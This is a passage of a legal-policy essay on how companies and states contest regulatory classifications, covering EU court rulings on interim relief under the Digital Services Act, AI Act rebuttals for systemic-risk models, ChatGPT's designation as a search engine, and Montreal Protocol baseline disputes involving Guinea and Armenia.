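Van der Woude suspended only the duty to publish the archive. Amazon still had to compile it, so that it could publish it soon after the ruling if it lost. This protected the trade secrets and would do fairly little harm to the public if Amazon turned out to be wrong.

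The Commission appealed, and Lars Bay Larsen, the vice-president of the Court of Justice, cancelled the suspension on 27 March 2024. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), he first dealt with a procedural error by the General Court, which had asked Amazon for further comments and relied on its answer about confidentiality without letting the Commission reply. He then decided for himself whether to suspend the archive.

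He agreed that Amazon had an arguable case, because it was not obvious whether a public archive respected Amazon's rights. He accepted only part of its argument on urgency. Amazon said it would permanently lose sellers and customers, but it had not identified any structural or legal obstacle to winning them back after an annulment. Its expert had described what might happen without assessing how likely it was.

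Bay Larsen did accept that disclosing trade secrets would cause irreparable harm, but for a slightly different reason. Van der Woude had stressed in September that readers could not unlearn the information, while Bay Larsen stressed that Amazon could never calculate its damages, because nobody could find out who had read the secrets and what they had done with them.

Amazon lost on the balance of interests. Bay Larsen reasoned that an annulment would still help Amazon without a suspension, because platforms must keep updating the archive and Amazon could then stop publishing details of its later campaigns. Advertising brought in only 7 per cent of its revenue, and the duty did not threaten its existence or long-term development. But a suspension could delay the law's protection for several years. It would also change the existing situation by freeing Amazon from a duty that other very large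 platforms had to meet.

A company can therefore prove that it will suffer irreparable harm and still have to bear that harm. Bay Larsen reached this result even though the Commission had not shown that a delay would permanently defeat the law's aims.

The archive was due in late August 2023, so Amazon delayed it by about seven months. If the September order had stood, the public would have waited about 27 months, until the General Court dismissed Amazon's lawsuit and held that the archive was justified. That ruling supports the reversal, although Amazon's appeal is pending and no judge could have known in March 2024, when the order was reversed, how the case would end.

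### Why ByteDance's case took eight months and Zalando's 26

Interim relief matters more when the main case is slow. The table shows the time from the filing of each lawsuit to the General Court's judgment. Zalando (2023) announced its filing date, and the filing dates for Meta and Apple are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-1078/23* (2024) and *Case T-1080/23* (2024).

| Company | Lawsuit | Judgment | Months |
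|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 16 November 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 8.0 |
| Zalando | 27 June 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 26.2 |
| Amazon | 5 July 2023 | 19 November 2025 | 28.5 |
| Meta | 15 November 2023 | 3 June 2026 | 30.6 |
| Apple | 16 November 2023 | 8 July 2026 | 31.7 |

ByteDance asked for an expedited procedure on the day it sued. It also submitted a shorter version of its application, offering to drop some of its arguments if the court agreed to the faster procedure. The General Court agreed three weeks later, held a hearing on 29 April 2024 and gave judgment eleven weeks after that. In an expedited case, the parties normally exchange one round of written arguments instead of two.

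Zalando's case moved slowly from the beginning, partly because others wanted to join it. According to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*, a German e-commerce association supported Zalando, while the European Parliament, the Council and the European Information Society Institute supported the Commission. The EU General Court was still dealing with the association's request to join in its order of 20 March 2024, *Zalando SE gegen Europäische Kommission*, almost nine months after Zalando sued. ByteDance sued nearly five months after Zalando but had its hearing less than six weeks after that order.

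The same kind of work slowed the other cases. On the same day, the EU General Court's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2024) dealt with a request to join Amazon's case and a request for confidential treatment. The EU General Court's *Apple v Commission* (2026) decided three lawsuits by Apple together, and six governments, institutions and private organisations took part in them. It also had to rule on the Commission's objections that two of the lawsuits were inadmissible.

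But some of the delay comes from the court rather than from the companies and their supporters. The EU General Court decided *Meta Platforms v Commission* (2026) exactly a year after the hearing. Apple waited more than eight and a half months between its hearing and the judgment, longer than ByteDance's whole case took. The judges can evidently work much faster when they prioritize a case, though they could not prioritize every case.

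ByteDance's challenge took eight months in the first court. Its appeal is still pending, more than three years after the dispute began. TikTok has had to comply with the obligations since March 2024.

### When a court should suspend the duties

A judge who refuses interim relief risks holding a company to duties that turn out to be unlawful, while one who grants it risks delaying duties that turn out to be valid.

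Let *p* be the chance that the challenger is right, *W* the harm of wrongly imposed duties, and *D* the harm of duties wrongly delayed. The expected harm of refusing is *pW*, and the expected harm of suspending is (1 − *p*)*D*. The judge should suspend only when

*pW* > (1 − *p*)*D*

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *D* / (*W* + *D*).

Suppose a platform has a 20 per cent chance of winning its challenge. Complying with its duties during the lawsuit would do it €40 million of harm that it could not recover, and suspending all of them until the lawsuit ends would do the public €30 million of harm. Refusing to suspend the duties has an expected cost of €8 million (0.2 × 40), against €24 million for suspending them (0.8 × 30), so the judge should refuse. The judge should suspend them only if the platform's chance of winning is above about 43 per cent.

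Suppose that one duty, the publication of trade secrets, causes €35 million of the harm to the platform, but that delaying it would cost the public only €5 million. The expected harm is then €7 million from enforcing this duty and €4 million from suspending it, so the judge should suspend it. For the remaining duties, the expected harm is €1 million from enforcement and €20 million from suspension. A judge who considers each duty separately can therefore cause less expected harm than one who suspends everything or nothing. Van der Woude went further in his order on the advertising archive and divided a single duty into compiling and publishing.

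In practice *p* seems to be low. The General Court has decided six companies' challenges to their own designations, and only Meta won anything. Six is too few for a reliable estimate, and a judge should in any case look at the particular arguments.

The EU's conditions resemble this rule but are stricter for the applicant. The urgency requirement excludes from *W* any loss that damages could compensate. A strong case cannot make up for a lack of urgency, so a company with a 90 per cent chance of winning would still get no suspension if it stood to lose only money.

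That would be fair if companies could count on getting the money back, but damages are hard to win, as the failed claim by the bank BdM Banca showed. Bay Larsen held that uncertainty about a future damages claim does not by itself make a loss irreparable. This keeps interim proceedings short but leaves some real harm out of *W*.

If the harm to the company from complying and the harm to the public from a suspension both grow at a steady rate, the length of the lawsuit doesn't affect which is greater. But when the obligation is to publish a trade secret, most of the harm to the company occurs at once, while the harm to the public from a suspension grows every month. Suspending that obligation is therefore easier to justify when the court can promise a quick judgment.

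### Why automatic suspension attracts hopeless cases

A law could avoid these difficult comparisons by suspending every contested decision. Under German administrative law, a challenge normally suspends an official decision, although there are many exceptions and the authority can order immediate enforcement. Automatic suspension protects people from officials' mistakes and gives the authority a reason to want a quick judgment.

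The difficulty is that delay is valuable to the challenger even if it loses. Suppose a company's duties cost it €1 million a month and a lawsuit costs €3 million in legal fees, including the other side's. If the lawsuit takes 26 months and suspends the duties, the company saves €26 million and comes out €23 million ahead with no chance of winning. In general, a hopeless challenge pays whenever

*bm* > *L*

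where *b* is the monthly cost of the duties, *m* the number of months and *L* the legal fees. Without a suspension, the same company would simply lose €3 million.

Faster courts reduce this incentive but do not easily remove it. If a ruling took eight months, as ByteDance's did, the company would still gain €5 million. The court would have to decide within three months to make the lawsuit pointless, and hopeless cases would take up judges' time and make it harder to rule that quickly.

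Automatic suspension would also change how companies conduct their cases. ByteDance dropped arguments to get a quick judgment, which made sense because its duties were about to begin. If suing had suspended those duties, ByteDance would have had a reason to keep every argument and ask for more time.

Both EU laws give companies several months before the duties begin. Every designated company gets this period whether it sues or not, so it creates no incentive to sue. It also gives the court time to decide on interim relief. The court ruled on ByteDance's application about four weeks before its duties began, but Amazon's application took longer, so Amazon needed a precautionary order.

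The burden of this system falls on the occasional company that wins its challenge, as Meta did over Marketplace. Interim relief is meant to prevent the worst cases, but it can't if judges set the standard for urgency too high.

### What the same delays would mean for AI

The largest AI models change much more in 26 months than an online shop does. If the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *g*^(*m*/12) during a dispute of *m* months.

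Sevilla and Roldán (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The table applies these growth rates to the durations of ByteDance's and Zalando's cases, and includes a lower rate in case growth has slowed since.

| Growth per year | Growth in 8 months | Growth in 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 10.8 times |
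| 4 times | 2.5 times | 20.2 times |
| 5 times | 2.9 times | 32.7 times |

If a developer contests its designation when the largest training runs use 10²⁶ FLOP, and that figure grows four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs would use about 2.5 to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP after eight months. After 26 months, the length of Zalando's case, they would use about 2 to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times the original level.

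How much this matters depends on what a suspension covers. If it covers only the contested model, the risk may shrink with time, because by the time the court rules, the largest new models would have used at least 20 times as much compute. If it covers everything the developer trains, the developer could build those new models without being subject to the stricter duties. A suspension during a dispute over a state's tier under a treaty would have this broader effect, because a tier applies to all of the state's data centres.

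Growth in compute also makes a long suspension worse than its length suggests. If the harm from each month's delay rose in proportion to compute, and compute grew fourfold a year, a 26-month delay would do almost 13 times as much harm as an eight-month one, although it lasts only about three times as long. Nobody knows whether harm rises in this way. A model trained with twenty times the compute is not necessarily twenty times as dangerous, but it may also have abilities that the smaller one lacked.

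The growth of AI can also increase *W*. A developer that must wait for a licence before each large training run falls further behind its competitors every month, and an annulment after 26 months would not restore its position. The burden of reporting accidents or admitting inspectors stays about the same each month, however fast the field moves. Rapid growth is therefore a strong reason to keep reporting and inspection in force during a dispute, but a less clear reason to keep limits on training.

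## Thresholds and rebuttal for AI models and services in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a very large general-purpose model can argue that the model does not belong in the Act's highest class for such models, but it must comply with the stricter duties for that class until the Commission agrees. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks the model creates, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties requires a licence before training, so complying during a dispute should do little lasting harm.

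### How a model enters the highest class

Two provisions govern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* give their wording as of July 2026. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which is ten million billion billion calculations.

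High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level rises as models improve. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it. The largest training run used about 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. If that figure has grown fourfold a year since, it was about 8 × 10²⁶ by the end of 2026, and a model just over the threshold used about one eightieth as much. Such a model is unlikely to be among the most advanced.

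Rebuttal should therefore get easier every year for models near the threshold. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and if compute has grown at close to that rate, the case for raising it is strong. A low threshold lets the Commission learn about more models early, but it also makes rebuttal, which was meant for exceptional cases, the usual way to avoid designation.

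### Notice before training ends

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold, because they reserve chips long before they use them. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks start. If it is under, the developer has to keep tracking its compute use, including any further training after release. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

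The Act's preamble gives a further reason for early notice, which is that the measures the law requires may be harder to take once a developer has released an open-source model (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*).

As under the Digital Markets Act, the company may present its rebuttal "with its notification". But an AI developer may have to describe a model that does not exist yet, unlike a company such as ByteDance, whose service millions of people already use. The guidelines therefore accept forecasts, such as those from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's test scores from those of smaller models.

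The early date creates a problem for a developer whose training run goes badly. Suppose it expects a strong model, so in January it notifies the Commission that it will use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes no rebuttal. In June the finished model is mediocre. Rebuttals are meant for such models, but the developer sent its notification five months earlier. The Commission could presumably still consider a rebuttal, but Article 52 doesn't oblige it to. If EU judges read "with its notification" as strictly as they did in ByteDance's case, the developer could not rely on the poor results in court either.

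### How Article 52 differs from the gatekeeper test

Article 52 is evidently based on Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, since both require "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and use the word "exceptionally". The table compares Article 52 with the text of the Digital Markets Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of legislation.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | Two months after meeting the thresholds | Two weeks after meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it |
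| What the company must show | The service lacks a gatekeeper quality "due to the circumstances in which the relevant core platform service operates" | The model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics" |
| "Manifestly" | In the law | Only in the Commission's guidelines |
| Market investigation | Possible | None |
| Commission's deadline | 45 working days to designate, reject the rebuttal or open an investigation | None |
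| Duties while the Commission decides | Not yet in force | In force |

The phrase "due to its specific characteristics" refers to the model itself. Microsoft could defend Edge by pointing to the popularity of Chrome, which is a fact about the market Edge competes in. An AI developer that says it has only a few hundred customers is making the same kind of argument, and the Commission could answer that its customer count is not a characteristic of the model.

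The Digital Markets Act uses the word "manifestly" as part of its test for whether a company gets a market investigation. Article 52 of the AI Act provides for no investigation and does not use the word, yet the Commission says in its guidelines that it will ask whether a developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A developer could argue in court that the Commission has borrowed a stricter test than the legislators chose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

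That argument may not help the developer much. The General Court derived its "high degree of plausibility" standard for ByteDance from both "manifestly" and "exceptionally", and Article 52 does contain "exceptionally". The developer's chances would improve if the Court of Justice, in ByteDance's appeal, based the standard on "manifestly" alone.

Without an investigation, there is also no middle outcome for a developer with substantial but inconclusive evidence. Under Article 52, the Commission must reject a rebuttal if the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer has not demonstrated that the model presents no systemic risks. If the arguments are sufficiently substantiated but do not demonstrate this, Article 52 requires neither rejection nor acceptance. A developer in that position would do best to offer the Commission more tests, since there is no formal stage for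 gathering them.

### Which evidence counts

The guidelines place the burden of proof on the developer. It can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risks.

For the first line, the developer should supply whatever it knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the following:

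- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the developer selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once

The Commission will weigh this material together with the training compute, including how far the model exceeds the threshold.

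On the second line, the Commission rules out safety measures as a defence. A developer cannot escape the class by promising to filter dangerous requests or restrict access, because the model still poses the risks those measures are supposed to control. Once the model is in the class, the developer can count the measures towards its duty to reduce risks. This is sensible, because the measures can fail or the developer can drop them, and the duties exist partly so that somebody checks them. The Digital Services Act treats a platform's precautions in much the same way.

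### A narrow model above the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model to draft, summarise and translate legal documents in the EU's 24 official languages. The model has 150 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the company trains it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

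6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company notifies the Commission and submits three benchmark scores. The model scores 88 per cent on a legal translation test. It solves 20 per cent of the problems on a programming test where the most advanced models solve 80 per cent. On a four-option multiple-choice biology test, it gets 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

The Commission would probably first consider whether the model is general-purpose. If it could do only a narrow set of tasks, it would not qualify, and the company would need no rebuttal. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video from text, unless its abilities are narrow. They give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that is not general-purpose because it only transcribes speech. A model that drafts contracts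 can probably also write letters, explain a statute and answer questions, so the company would be unwise to rely only on the argument that its model is narrow.

Next, the Commission would want to know what caused the low scores. If the model answers biology questions badly because the company left biology out of the training data, it lacks the ability. If it could answer them but the company trained it to refuse, the low score reflects a safety measure, which doesn't count. The company could settle this by testing a version of the model from before the refusal training.

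Test conditions also matter. The Commission asks about tools because a model that solves 20 per cent of programming problems in one attempt may solve many more when it can run its code and correct the errors. If the scores are forecasts, the Commission would need to see the smaller models on which they are based. It would also ask about plans for further training. The guidelines treat everything the company does to the model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a later version with strong programming skills could undo the rebuttal.

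The model's compute would help the company's case, because 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 2 per cent of the compute of a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three benchmarks are still too few, because the company chose them. Poor results on a wide range of tests, run with tools and without refusals, would be convincing.

The 88 per cent result is the hardest point for the company. If no other model translates legal texts as well, the company's model exceeds the most advanced models in one respect, and the guidelines do not settle how many capabilities a model has to match. The company could use its second line of argument here. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, and skill at translating contracts is unlikely to cause it.

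### Which duties apply while the Commission decides

Under the guidelines, presenting a rebuttal does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for the class. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same dates. Acceptance therefore does not lift the duties retroactively, even if the developer was right from the start.

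Because the duties already apply, developers gain nothing from delay, but the Commission has little reason to hurry. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines, but none for rebuttals. Under general EU law, a developer that hears nothing can call on the Commission to act, then sue if it has taken no position two months later. A fixed deadline like the 45 working days in the Digital Markets Act would protect developers better, at no obvious risk to anyone else.

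Developers get a better hearing than ByteDance had. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission promises to send the developer a draft decision and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal.

An acceptance is not final. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also add the model to the class later by designation.

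### Designation by the Commission and later reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative in two situations. Under Article 52(4), it can use criteria in an annex to the Act to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also prompt such a designation. The panel had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 52(1), the Commission can designate a model whose developer failed to notify it. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the developer may be fined.

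Only developers of models designated under Article 52(4) have an express right to request reassessment. They must wait six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and the Commission may still decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months. A developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer, so it has to go to court.

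Article 52(5) does not allow reassessment of a model that entered the class by crossing the threshold, whether its developer lost a rebuttal or never made one. This gap is strange because such a model may need reassessment most. A platform can lose users and fall below 45 million, as Stripchat did, but the compute that went into a model never decreases. A model at the frontier in 2026 may be far behind it in 2029 and still be over the threshold. Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, the Commission can reconsider any designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially, a route Meta used for Marketplace. The Commission must also review gatekeepers at least every three years.

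Many developers will avoid the problem by withdrawing old models from the market, but those that have published a model for anyone to download cannot effectively withdraw it. Extending Article 52(5) to every model in the class would close the gap, and the six-month wait would keep the number of requests manageable.

### No public rebuttal so far

No provider had publicly reported a rebuttal under Article 52 by early December 2026, and the Commission had not announced one. Developers have had to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models since 2 August 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year later. This allows it to demand access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

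The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties.

The absence of publicly known rebuttals is weak evidence that no developer has tried one. Developers file notifications through a confidential system, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a successful rebuttal would only keep a model off that list, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons. If a developer sued over a failed rebuttal, outsiders could learn about it more easily than about a successful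 one. Without published reasons, later developers would lack the guidance that companies under the Digital Markets Act get from decisions such as those on Edge and Bing.

Rebuttal attempts may also be rare. A company that advertises its model as one of the best in the world will not want to tell the Commission that the model is mediocre. Attempts are most likely to come from providers of specialised models and of models only slightly over the threshold.

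### ChatGPT as a search engine

Unlike the AI Act, which classifies models, the Digital Services Act classifies the services people use. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Search engines have the same user threshold as platforms. According to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026), ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act.

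Given this figure, OpenAI has little to contest. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the designation rests on numbers the companies declared themselves. OpenAI's 159.1 million covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. To get below the threshold, OpenAI would have to exclude more than 114 million of them, or 72 per cent, whereas Zalando needed to exclude 46 per cent of its users and failed.

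ChatGPT's classification as a search engine is more debatable, because people also use it to write, program or talk without searching the web. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ChatGPT has met this definition since it gained access to the web. They add that OpenAI has treated it as a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024. These reports would make it hard for OpenAI to persuade a court that ChatGPT is not a search engine.

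The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, concludes that the designation covers its information retrieval but not its conversational function. She also notes that the platform label would have brought a safe harbour, which protects a service from liability for content that others provide. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare the decision with the one on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

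The provider of a designated service must assess risks from the service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. If they are right, OpenAI would have to examine the risks of ordinary conversations even though the chat function's users were not counted for the designation. OpenAI could separately contest this wider duty if the Commission insisted on it.

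OpenAI had not publicly challenged the designation by early December 2026. The list of court cases that Peers updated on 18 October includes none brought by OpenAI. The deadline for suing, two months and ten days from notice of the decision, passed around 10 November, although a lawsuit filed just before then might not be public yet.

OpenAI may also benefit from having its chatbot classed as a search engine. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission decided in July 2026 that chatbots with search functions can get access to Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. If OpenAI wants the data, it has a reason not to argue before the EU courts that its chatbot isn't a search engine.

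The two classifications are independent. If OpenAI persuaded the Commission that the model behind ChatGPT presented no systemic risks under the AI Act, ChatGPT would still be a very large online search engine, because that classification depends only on its number of users and its category of service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission might one day also designate ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act, if OpenAI meets the gatekeeper thresholds. OpenAI could then attempt a rebuttal, perhaps by comparing the use of ChatGPT's search function with that of Google Search, as Microsoft did for Bing.

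## How states contest their classification under existing treaties

A company that disagrees with the Commission can go to court, but a state that disagrees with its classification under a treaty usually has to persuade the other states, which make the final decision, often on a committee's advice. Two international systems have classified states by numbers for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out ozone-depleting substances, gives developing countries an easier timetable if they use little of those substances. The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries and removes a country once its figures have improved enough, a step called graduation. The list is not a treaty, but trade and aid arrangements give benefits to the countries on it.

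### The limit of 0.3 kilograms per person

*Article 5* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, allowed a developing country to delay the original limits by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the substances in Annex A. These were mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country could qualify on the day the Protocol took effect for it, or at any later time until 1 January 1999.

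Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, weighted by how much each substance harms the ozone layer. A country of 10 million people reaches the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person at 3,000 weighted tonnes. If it reports 3,200 tonnes and then finds records of 400 tonnes of exports it had overlooked, its calculated consumption falls from 0.32 to 0.28 kilograms per person and it qualifies.

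The country must also be a developing country, a term the parties never defined. In *Decision IV/7* of 1992, they chose to consider each application individually, whereas members of the World Trade Organization declare themselves developing countries. South Africa applied in 1997. According to the decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the parties noted that other environmental agreements treated South Africa as a developing country and that its consumption had been below 0.3 kilograms when it joined. South Africa also promised not to return to substances it had already phased out or ask for money to meet commitments that developed countries had made before that year's meeting. An applicant could thus strengthen its case by giving up some of the benefits, which a company contesting an EU designation cannot do.

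In 1993 the parties noted in *Decision V/4* that Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates consumed too much to come under Article 5, which gives countries an easier timetable. The parties promised to revise this if further data justified it. At the same meeting they moved Malta and Bahrain into Article 5, backdated to 1991, because new data put both under the limit. The other six also came under Article 5 later, and all except Cyprus remain there.

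Crossing the limit in the other direction had milder consequences. Article 5 forbids a country with the easier timetable to exceed 0.3 kilograms per person, but a country that did so kept its status. Under *Decision IV/15*, the parties would consider its situation case by case at its request, and a committee could recommend a schedule for reducing consumption, and technical and financial help. This approach suited a treaty meant to keep poor countries in and cut their use, but it would suit a treaty less well if the threshold were meant to catch states whose activity was growing.

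Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia asked to give up their Article 5 status between 2000 and 2013, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on definitions and classification*. All five joined the EU during those years, and EU law required faster reductions anyway, so the easier Article 5 timetable had lost most of its value to them.

### Countries without reliable data

Many developing countries could not say how much they consumed. In 1994 the parties agreed in *Decision VI/5* that the secretariat would classify such countries provisionally, using whatever information it had. A country could hold provisional Article 5 status for two years, then would lose it unless it reported data. If it had asked the treaty's committees for help, it could get an extension of up to two more years.

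Without the time limit, a country with high consumption would have had an incentive never to finish counting it. To soften the limit, the parties agreed that the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying, would keep paying for projects it had approved during the provisional period, even if the data later moved the country out of Article 5. The Fund would approve no new projects while the country was outside Article 5.

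The same decision lets a country correct its figures for a past year, but the correction cannot change its classification for that year. Brunei's revised data put its 1994 consumption below the limit, but in 1997 the parties recalled in *Decision IX/33* that they could not reclassify it for 1994 on that basis. The rule discourages states from revising old figures to gain a better status, but it also means that a classification based on an honest mistake stands for that year.

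### Why states dispute their baselines

Disputes over figures now mostly concern baselines. A country's baseline is its consumption in certain reference years, and the Protocol sets the country's later limits as percentages of it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Protocol. These refrigerants do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Under the amendment, most developing countries may consume 100 per cent of their HFC baseline until 2028, 90 per cent from 2029, 70 per cent from 2035, 50 per cent from 2040 and 20 per cent from 2045.

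For these countries the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2020, 2021 and 2022, plus 65 per cent of the baseline for an older group of refrigerants, HCFCs. The West African state of Guinea revised both parts in 2025. Its new HFC figures average 1,779,953 tonnes, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, and its new HCFC baseline is about 29,232 tonnes:

1,779,953 + 0.65 × 29,232 ≈ 1,798,954 tonnes

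A higher baseline raises every later limit. Armenia has asked to raise its baseline by 266,218 tonnes, or 56 per cent. Its yearly limits from 2024 to 2044 add up to 16.4 times its baseline, so the change would allow it about 4.4 million more tonnes over those 21 years. States can therefore gain by overstating their past consumption, so the other parties have reason to ask for proof.

States sometimes ask for a lower baseline. Brazil reduced its figure for 2022 by 12 per cent because the government had counted some licences that importers later cancelled or let expire unused. Belize found that it had converted units wrongly and asked in 2026 for a 67 per cent cut.

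### The evidence and the committee

The parties set the requirements in 2003 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/19*. A state must identify the year whose figure it thinks is wrong and propose a new figure. It must explain how it collected the old data, why they are incorrect, and how it checked the new data. It should also supply supporting documents, such as invoices, customs and shipping papers from the state or its trading partners, surveys, and information on economic trends. No single document is required, because the decision recognizes that original papers may no longer exist.

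The secretariat checks the material and passes it to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten states that reviews compliance. The committee can consult the agencies that helped the state collect its data. If the committee needs more information, it asks the state to invite a representative to inspect the evidence on site. Turkmenistan supported a request in 2007 by inspecting the places where people used methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the parties found its evidence sufficient in *Decision XIX/24*.

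When the committee is satisfied, it sends a draft decision to the Meeting of the Parties, which all member states can attend. The parties can set the date when the new figure takes effect. For example, they accepted Mexico's request to raise its 1998 consumption figure for a solvent from zero to 187.517 tonnes, and applied the revised baseline to 2005 and later years, according to the decision in InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties.

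Because the reviewers are states, members withdraw when the committee discusses their own country, as Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia did in July 2026. The review also depends on the parties agreeing on the committee's members. That month, the parties held an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok to settle its outstanding membership, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a reporting service on environmental talks.

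### Guinea's request, refused and then accepted

Guinea's HFC request initially failed. In mid-2025 the committee found the country's information insufficient and asked it for licences, customs papers, invoices or similar documents by 15 September.

Guinea could supply only some of the documents. Companies said that the pandemic had disrupted their records, and a fire at the customs office had destroyed import permits. Guinea sent reports from the importers instead. These listed the number of gas cylinders, the substances in them and their weight, and the secretariat found that the totals matched Guinea's claim.

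The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) describes the committee's discussion when it met again on 31 October and 1 November. Some members still saw discrepancies and asked why Guinea should fare better than Armenia. Others answered that the gap in Armenia's figures was much larger, and the secretariat said that Guinea's documents fully supported its request. The committee recommended approving the change, and the parties did so that November.

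Guinea therefore won within months of its first refusal, even though it relied on reports from importers, which are weaker evidence than invoices because an importer could write them afterwards to suit the government. The reports did at least include cylinder counts and weights that the secretariat could add up and compare.

### Armenia's request, refused five times

Armenia's request came before the committee twice in 2024, twice in 2025 and once in 2026. Each time, the committee found the evidence insufficient.

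The difficulty is that Armenia does not monitor trade with the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union that includes Russia. An Armenian official estimated that 90 per cent of HFC purchases went through two online marketplaces based in Russia. One told the government about 7 tonnes of deliveries between 2020 and 2025, which it had identified with AI tools, but it did not consider the list complete. The other gave no figures. Armenia also had invoices from one importer for about 33 tonnes in 2020.

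Armenia therefore relied on a survey of how much refrigerant people used. The committee objected that nobody had independently checked the survey and that use differs from consumption as the treaty defines it. A repair shop that fills an air conditioner in 2022 with gas imported in 2018 adds to use in 2022 but not to imports that year.

Several members sympathised, and some asked what more Armenia could reasonably provide. But members also worried about the precedent for other countries in customs unions. The General Court reasoned similarly when it made Zalando bear the consequences of not having collected data. This reasoning is harsher on Armenia, which cannot order a Russian marketplace to disclose its records, though it could have enforced its own rule that each delivery needs a permit.

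In 2025, the committee offered Armenia an independent check of its reference years, which the Multilateral Fund would pay for. Armenia accepted, and the committee expects the results in 2027, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's July 2026 report. The request could then succeed about three years after the committee first discussed it. An independent check in 2024 would have saved much of that time, because such checks normally take six months to a year.

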